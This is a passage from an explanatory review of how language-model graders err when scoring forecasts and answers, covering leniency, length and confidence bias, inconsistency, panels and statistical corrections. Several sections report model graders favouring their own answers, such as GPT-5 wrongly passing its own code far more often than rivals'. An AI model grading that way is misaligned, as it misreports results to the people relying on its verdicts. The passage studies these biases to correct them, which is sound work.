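Removing the reference would avoid the conflict, but graders then accept too many wrong answers. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, when they compared the same graders with and without a reference in three languages. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the graders' right-or-wrong verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with the human labels available for some of the answers.

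*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes the same pattern in programming. Fourteen models checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and most of the models accepted nearly all of it, correct or not. Numerical scores have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders without reference answers, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

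Leniency helps weak forecasters most. If a grader accepts every right answer and half the wrong ones, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time scores 90%, and one who is right 40% of the time scores 70%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference helps a grader on 500 pairs of answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant facts, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Some of that last gain arose because the correct answers repeated the reference, which made them easy to recognize.

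On summaries, which can be good in many different ways, the same study's grader flagged more correct sentences as errors when it had a reference, though the increase was small enough to be chance. The grader in the fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues, which used official replies as references, also tended to be too strict. A reference therefore largely stops graders from being too lenient on questions with one short answer, but on long answers and expert judgments it can make them too strict instead.

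### Favouring its own answers

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to give its own answers, or those of closely related models, higher grades than they deserve. It is hard to measure, since a model may rank its own answers first because they are the best.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing how different graders rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. If the other seven models ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, that model's bias is one place. The average bias was 1.22 places. The table shows four of the graders.

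| Grader | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Places higher than other graders ranked its answers | Points higher than other graders scored its answers (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other graders usually ranked them first too. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other graders gave them, yet ranked them more than two places higher than those graders did. Scores are a poor way to detect self-preference because a harsh grader can score its own answers low and its rivals' answers even lower.

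Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed their comparison with doctors' judgments, so the graders may sometimes have been right about their own answers when the others were wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and will then often choose a wrong answer regardless of its source.

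To separate a grader's preference for its own answers from its uncertainty about which answer is better, one study looked at questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a rival's. It compared how often the grader voted for its own answer with how often it voted for another model's equally bad answer. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. For example, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own inferior answers to reading questions 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of this remained after accounting for uncertainty. Some self-preference did remain, and most of the graders were older models.

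Clear criteria don't remove model graders' bias toward their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They counted how often graders marked a criterion as met when it wasn't. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake for its own code as for code by unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. Most graders had much smaller ratios, and some had no ratio above 1. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may simply misunderstand it again when grading, but the result is unfair to other models either way.

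Self-preference probably has little effect when a grader compares a short forecast with a recorded outcome, because the grader has little to judge subjectively. An older study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found no significant self-preference when graders had reference answers. The risk is greater for long explanations. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100 on medical conversations graded with subjective criteria.

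Hiding the author's name is easy but doesn't remove self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the graders must have been responding to something in the text. In Chae and colleagues' experiment with story ingredients, however, the label alone swayed all ten graders. The words "your own selection" may have more effect than a model's name because the grader doesn't have to recognize the name as its own. Organizers should still hide the author, but they should also avoid using a competitor, or a model from a competitor's family, as the grader.

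### Length, confidence and order

Longer answers tend to get better grades. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustments for the question, the grader and the model that wrote the answer. In simulated conversations with patients, the advantage was between 1.66 and 3 places. Part of this advantage is fair, because completeness was one of the criteria and longer answers can be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers received high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

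Confident wording may also raise an answer's grade. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) built a test of 5,120 short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English. The answers differ in whether they are correct and whether they are assertive or hedged, so researchers can separate the effect of style from that of accuracy. A small pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging, but the paper's title suggests a smaller effect, in which confidence mainly decides close cases.

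Forecasters should hedge when they are unsure, so a penalty for hedging would be especially unfair to them. For short forecasts, organizers can give the grader only the answer, such as "Yulia Svyrydenko", and put the probability straight into the scoring rule. The grader then sees neither the hedging nor the explanation, so neither can bias the grade.

A grader comparing two answers side by side may favour whichever comes first or last. Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the grader picked different winners. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the eight answers and adjusted for position, which left their estimate of self-preference unchanged. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, avoided the problem by grading each answer in a separate prompt. Forecasts can be graded against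 the outcome, so there is seldom a reason to compare them side by side. The reference and the forecast should still appear in the same order every time, as they did in the legal study by Nagl and colleagues.

### Repeated runs

A grader can also give the same answer different grades on different runs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models each grade a sample of texts three times and counted how often two runs disagreed.

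| Grader | Summaries, scored from 1 to 5 | Medical answers, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent grader, partly because Han and Kim had turned off its randomness as far as possible. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. In one preliminary check, under one criterion, an answer should fail if it asked the user follow-up questions. The answer being graded contained only follow-up questions. Haiku correctly explained that the answer failed, but marked the criterion as met.

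Averaging several runs of a model grader reduces the variation between them but doesn't remove a bias. When GPT-4o had to grade answers to science questions against absurd reference answers, combining several runs hardly changed its errors.

### Panels of different models

A panel of graders should do better than repeated runs of one grader if its members make different mistakes. *GPBam* (2026), a test of German public law, uses graders from three developers and takes the median of their scores, so that one harsh or generous grader has little effect. The panel also grades some essays of known quality, including the reference solution and a solution to a different case. This helps identify unfit graders, such as any that give a good mark to the solution for the different case.

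Pombal and colleagues combined five models from different families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), however, the median of three language models never beat the most accurate single grader and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. The researchers chose that grader using the same data, which favours it, but the errors were also correlated. When another grader made a mistake on medical answers, the three models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

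Agreement among graders is much less informative when they share errors. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of answers and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is wrong about 1.5% of the time. Now suppose they are all wrong on 10% of answers for the same reason, such as outdated training data, and their other errors are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time, but a unanimous verdict is now wrong about 14% of the time.

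Models can also agree with each other more than experts do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners scored the same Thai bar exam answer at 1, 7 and 8 points, while three models scored it at 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The strictest examiner gave almost no credit because the answer omitted the decisive legal provision. The models noticed the same omission but treated it as a smaller fault, and their agreement with each other doesn't show which examiner was right.

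*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the same thing with human rights cases and concluded that "reliability is not validity". Three model graders agreed with each other more than three people did, but their scores followed a different pattern from the people's. The models still ranked the three methods under test in the same order as the people did, so a panel of model graders may be good enough for a clear ranking even when its individual scores don't match people's.

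### Clearer rubrics

Rewriting an ambiguous criterion should help graders agree. Small changes in wording usually matter little, but negative wording can cause errors. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), rewording a criterion without changing its meaning reversed only about 3% of verdicts. Inverting the criteria so that the right answer changed from "yes" to "no" reduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 96.6% to 38.6%. Criteria for forecasts should therefore ask whether something happened, not whether it failed to happen.

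Han and Kim tested whether a model can clarify a rubric without human help. They split each rubric into smaller criteria and had five models apply them to sample texts. An editor model then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement and, as a control, an equal number of others chosen at random.

On news summaries, the targeted changes raised agreement among the models from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting random criteria barely changed it. But the targeted changes did not improve the models' agreement with human experts. Kendall's tau was 0.501 before them and 0.494 after, a difference well within chance, and it was 0.516 after the random changes. On medical answers and chatbot conversations, the targeted changes had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

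The editor could see where the models disagreed but not what the people who wrote the rubric had meant. Suppose five models disagree about whether Belgium's new coalition is "centrist". An editor might define the word to mean that every party in the coalition is centrist, and all five models would then reject the forecast. If the organizers had meant that most of the parties are centrist, all five models would now agree on the wrong answer, when some had been right before. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among models to find ambiguous criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

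## How much do grading errors change a ranking, and can they be corrected?

A grader's mistakes matter in a tournament only if they change the ranking. A few errors on particular answers can reverse a ranking that many errors on other answers might leave unchanged. Feng and colleagues derived a formula that distinguishes errors that change the ranking from errors that don't.

### Which errors move a comparison

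Suppose Ann and Ben give probabilities *a* and *b* that the same claim is true. Let *y* be 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and let *s* be the grader's verdict, which may be wrong. Under that verdict, Ann's Brier score minus Ben's is

(*a* − *s*)² − (*b* − *s*)² = *a*² − *b*² − 2*s*(*a* − *b*).

The true difference has *y* in place of *s*. Subtracting it leaves −2(*a* − *b*)(*s* − *y*). Over many claims, the grader therefore shifts the difference between the two forecasters by

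−2 Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of each claim, or 1 divided by the number of claims if they all count equally. Each claim contributes the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the grading error. If Ann says 90%, Ben says 50% and the grader rejects a true claim, the shift is −2 × 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8, which turns Ann's lead of 0.24 on that claim into a deficit of 0.56.

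When two forecasters are compared, wrongly rejecting a claim helps the one who was less confident in it, and wrongly accepting a claim helps the one who was more confident. If both gave the claim the same probability, the error doesn't change the gap between their scores. The next table applies this to 100 true claims. Ann says 90% and Ben 60% on 30 of them, Ann says 60% and Ben 90% on 10, and they give the same probability on the other 60.

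| Ten true claims that the grader rejects | Ann's average score minus Ben's |
|---|---|
| None (no errors) | −0.03 |
| Ten on which they agree | −0.03 |
| Five on which Ann is more confident and five on which Ben is | −0.03 |
| Ten on which Ann is more confident | +0.03 |
| Ten on which Ben is more confident | −0.09 |

The grader is 90% accurate in each of the last four rows, yet Ann loses in one and triples her lead in another, so a grader's accuracy alone can't show whether its ranking is right.

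Forecasters often give different free-text answers to the same question, and the grader can make a separate mistake on each. Under the single-guess score (2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave the answer), a mistake changes the score by 2*q*. Rejecting a right answer lowers the score by 1.8 points if the forecaster gave it 90%, but by only 0.4 if the forecaster gave it 20%. Mistakes on confident answers therefore distort comparisons the most, even between two equally confident forecasters, because the grader may misgrade only one of their answers.

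### A comparison that flipped

In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, two language models answered trivia-style questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then looked for rules that would improve on these estimates, such as fitting a curve to earlier results or giving every answer the same probability. They used exact matching to grade the answers when fitting and choosing the rules, and finalized everything before people graded a separate set of answers.

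People judged 141 of those answers right or wrong. The chosen rules had led the models' own estimates by 0.239 Brier points, but under the human grades they trailed by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). They trailed under either of the two annotators' grades.

All 48 of exact matching's errors were rejections of right answers, so each one favoured the less confident figure. Together they caused a shift of 0.342 points. By the formula, the chosen rules must have given those 48 answers probabilities about 50 points lower, on average, than the models had. Someone who used only answers with at least 80% confidence would have used 57 fewer right answers per 100 with the chosen rules, and avoided only 8 more wrong ones.

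The result was much weaker on new questions. The rule chosen using exact matching beat the models' own estimates by 0.121 points when graded by exact matching, but the models' own estimates were ahead by 0.017 when graded by humans, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The pilot shows that grading errors can reverse a comparison, but not how often they do.

Model graders can also distort a comparison. The researchers used one that scored answers on a five-point scale to compare pairs of confidence rules on several groups of answers. Its consistent errors shifted the comparison away from the human result in 29 of 48 cases when one language model did the grading and in 21 when another did. In one group, the grader picked the wrong rule on every run. When the researchers shuffled its errors among similar answers, it still picked the wrong rule in only 8.2% of the shuffles, so the wrong choice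 depended on which answers had the errors.

A more accurate grader doesn't always pick a better rule. In a later test on 998 answers, FactForm picked a rule 0.002 points worse than the best one, as did six of the eight simpler graders. The other two, exact matching and word overlap, did clearly worse, by 0.042.

### Why a strict grader punishes honesty

Strict errors also give forecasters a reason to understate their confidence. The right-or-wrong model grader in Feng's main test rejected 19.8% of right answers and accepted 2.7% of wrong ones. If a forecaster is right 90% of the time, this grader accepts

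0.9 × 0.802 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.72

of the answers. The Brier score rewards forecasters for predicting the grader's verdict, so the best report is 72%. An honest report of 90% has an expected score of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for 72%. It does no better than a report of 55%, even though the true expected scores are 0.09 for 90% and 0.21 for 55%.

### Scores that cancel the errors

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to remove this bias when the organizers know the grader's error rates. Let *e* be the share of right answers that the grader rejects and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For a given report, let *S*₁ be the ordinary score if the answer is right and *S*₀ the score if it is wrong. The organizers need a score *U* for accepted answers and a score *V* for rejected ones that average out to the correct values:

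right answer: (1 − *e*)*U* + *eV* = *S*₁

wrong answer: *fU* + (1 − *f*)*V* = *S*₀

Solving these two equations gives the surrogate scoring rule:

*U* = [(1 − *f*)*S*₁ − *eS*₀] ÷ (1 − *e* − *f*)

*V* = [(1 − *e*)*S*₀ − *fS*₁] ÷ (1 − *e* − *f*)

For a report of 90%, *S*₁ is 0.01 and *S*₀ is 0.81. With the error rates above, 1 − *e* − *f* is 0.775, so *U* = (0.973 × 0.01 − 0.198 × 0.81) ÷ 0.775 = −0.19. Similarly, *V* = 0.84. For a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, the table compares the honest report of 90% with the report of 72%. Lower scores are better.

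| Report | Surrogate score if accepted | Surrogate score if rejected | Expected ordinary score from the grader's verdicts | Expected surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.19 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 72% | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

An accepted answer can score below zero, which is better than a perfect score. This makes up for the right answers that the grader rejects. The expected surrogate score equals the expected score under the true verdicts, so honest reporting again gives the best expected score. The same method works with any proper scoring rule.

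However, single scores become noisier. The gap between *U* and *V* is the ordinary gap divided by 1 − *e* − *f*, so the variance grows by the square of that factor. It grows about 1.7 times for this grader, and 25 times for one that rejects 40% of right answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones. When *e* and *f* add up to 1, the verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

The method also assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A grader that rejects hedged answers more often would break this assumption, because hedged answers tend to come with lower probabilities.

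Liu and Chen also found a way to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. If three graders judge the same answers, the organizers can count how often one of them accepts an answer, how often two both accept it and how often all three do. These frequencies give three equations for *e*, *f* and the share of right answers. The equations have a unique solution if the organizers know whether right or wrong answers are more common. But this works only if the graders make mistakes independently. Model graders often share mistakes, and some of these shared errors would then be counted as evidence of accuracy.

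Such methods are useful when checking outcomes is expensive. In *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), forecasters predicted whether about 3,000 social science findings would replicate, of which other teams planned to test only about 250. The project therefore used surrogate scores to reward forecasts whose outcomes nobody would check. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used similar scores to identify good forecasters before any outcomes were known.

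### When the grader treats forecasters differently

The same idea can correct a forecaster's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true accuracy = (share accepted − *f*) ÷ (1 − *e* − *f*).

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It accepts 54% of the answers from a model that is right 40% of the time, and the formula corrects this to (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.40. Without the correction, this grader overrates models that are less than 75% accurate and underrates those that are more accurate.

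Correcting everyone's scores with the same pair of error rates is risky. Suppose Ann and Ben are both right 70% of the time, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. It rejects 30% of Ann's right answers, perhaps because she writes long sentences, and 10% of Ben's, so it accepts 49% of her answers and 63% of his. If the organizers correct both figures with the average rejection rate of 20%, they get about 61% and 79%. The correction widens the false gap from 14 points to 17.5.

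*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With a second grader, Gemma scored 11.5 points behind before the correction and 21.8 points behind after it.

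Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The value of 1 − *e* − *f* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends publishing 1 − *e* − *f* for each model, along with the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a correction between the models, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the graders' error rates for them were not clearly different. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

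### Correcting the average with a human-graded sample

Organizers can avoid estimating error rates by having people grade a random sample of the answers. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses such a sample to correct the average of a much larger set of grades assigned by a model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method directly to the difference between two systems' scores.

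Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same 1,000 questions and a person checks 100 of them, chosen at random. On the other 900, the model grader puts Ann's average Brier score 0.02 above Ben's, so she is behind. On the 100 checked questions, the model's grades put her 0.03 behind, but the person's grades put her 0.01 ahead. The model's grades therefore overstate Ann's score relative to Ben's by 0.04, and the corrected difference is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, which puts Ann ahead.

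The full formula includes a weight *λ*, which determines how much the result relies on the model:

corrected difference = *λM* + (*H* − *λm*).

*M* is the average model-graded difference on the unchecked questions, while *m* and *H* are the model-graded and human-graded differences on the checked ones. The example uses *λ* = 1. Setting *λ* = 0 would use only the human grades. The best *λ* depends on how closely the model's differences follow the human ones, so a model whose differences barely follow them gets almost no weight.

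For any *λ* fixed in advance, the expected result equals the difference people would have found by grading every answer. This holds even if the grader treats Ann and Ben differently, because the person checks answers from both. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting the probability that a person would accept their answer.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already graded. With one model grader, the 95% intervals from raw scores contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human grades alone. When the human sample was small, a standard significance test could give too many false positives, and a permutation test was more reliable.

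In Fiedler's biology example, prediction-powered inference could not fully correct for a poor grader. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. In three of four versions of the analysis, the interval excluded the true lead.

The human-graded sample also has to come from the same tournament. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. In an old tournament where forecasters were right 80% of the time, the grader understated accuracy by 16 points. In a new one where they are right 30% of the time, it understates accuracy by only 6, so adding the old correction would overshoot by 10. The error-rate formula still works here, since 24% ÷ 0.8 = 30%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It is the better choice for reusing old human grades if the grader's error rates are the same for the new forecasters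 as for the old ones, but grading a fresh random sample is safer.

Neither method corrects mistakes by the human graders, such as a preference for long answers.

### How many human grades does this save?

The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the human grades and the model's. When comparing forecasters, this means the correlation between the two sets of score differences. If people grade *n* of *N* answers, the corrected result is about as precise as one based on

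*n* ÷ [1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

human grades alone. The table applies the formula to 100 human grades out of 1,000 answers.

| Squared correlation | Equivalent number of human grades |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 |
| 0.4 | 156 |
| 0.6 | 217 |
| 0.8 | 357 |

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) checked this formula in simulations and recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4. Below 0.2, the benefit can almost disappear, and organizers may as well use the human grades alone. Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human grades for each system.

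Short forecasts should be well above these thresholds. The two matchers that Chandak and colleagues used agreed on about 97% of answers. If a grader agreed with people that often, and each accepted a fifth of the answers, the squared correlation would be about 0.82. With that grader, 100 human grades would estimate one forecaster's accuracy as precisely as about 380 would without it.

The error-rate method saves human grading only if the grader is accurate enough. Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers to measure the error rates of the grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, the accuracy estimate would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even with unlimited grades from the grader. If people instead graded 200 of the model's answers by hand and ignored the grader, the margin would be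 about 7 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction has the advantage. A grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be more than about 85% accurate, and the advantage is greatest for models that are right about half the time. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

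Some judgments need experts, however closely LLM ratings correlate with human ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a way to calculate how many human ratings are needed for a given precision, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for normative questions such as safety and mental health.

Model grades need correction even when they agree closely with people's grades. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, tests on uncorrected model grades produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. On yes/no grades, the false-positive rate could be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81, instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because a grader with little random error but a slight bias towards one system produces narrow intervals around the wrong number.

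Researchers also shouldn't use the same human grades both to improve the grader's prompt and to correct its results. The grader would then look more accurate on the answers humans graded than it is on the rest, so the correction would be too small.

### Comparing forecasters in practice

A fair comparison gives every forecaster the same questions. For each question, the organizers subtract one forecaster's score from the other's, then average the differences. Because a surprising event worsens both forecasters' scores, much of its effect cancels out. In Gao's translation data, comparing systems without pairing their scores raised the variance of the corrected difference by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

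In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) used paired differences to compare six models on resolved Polymarket questions. They calculated an interval for each difference with the bootstrap, which draws questions at random, with repeats, and recalculates the difference thousands of times. On the more recent questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 Brier points worse than Opus 4.1, and the interval excluded zero.

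That interval accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not for errors in the recorded outcomes. If the two models' probabilities differed by 20 points on every question whose recorded outcome was wrong, and every error favoured the older model, then by Feng's formula errors on just 2.3% of the questions would produce the whole difference. FutureSearch's system for resolving questions made errors on an estimated 4.9% of them. Real errors would partly cancel out, but anyone relying on a difference this small needs to check the recorded outcomes as well as the interval.

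To include grading error in the interval, the organizers can resample the human-checked and unchecked questions separately and repeat the whole correction each time. They should keep both forecasters' scores for a question together. They should also keep questions about the same event, such as an election, together because their results are not independent.

Comparing more forecasters requires more questions. Arawjo compared eight prompts, which makes 28 pairs, on samples of 20 items scored right or wrong. The highest-scoring prompt was not actually the best one 43% of the time. Even after a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of samples. A method better suited to small samples almost never missed a true difference, but it could rarely tell the prompts apart. With 80 items, it could rule out the worst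 prompt 97% of the time. Organizers of a tournament with few questions should therefore expect to report ties.

Human checks are most useful where the forecasters differ most. Suppose Ann and Ben give probabilities for the same 1,000 claims, 5 points apart on 800 of them and 40 points apart on the other 200. A grading error shifts the difference between their total scores by 0.1 in the first group and by 0.8 in the second. If errors are equally common in both groups, the best way to allocate 100 checks is to check about 33 random claims from the first group and 67 from the second. This gives about the same precision as 236 checks spread evenly over all the claims.

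The organizers then have to weight the results, or the second group will count for too much. Each checked claim in the first group stands for about 24 claims, and each one in the second for about 3. Feng and colleagues used such weights when they tested FactForm, because they had concentrated their human checks on answers where the graders disagreed.

When forecasters write their own answers, the checks should focus on questions where they gave different answers, especially confident ones. If two forecasters gave the same answer in different words, the organizers can group those answers and grade them once. A grading mistake then affects both forecasters, and it changes how they compare only to the extent that their probabilities differ.
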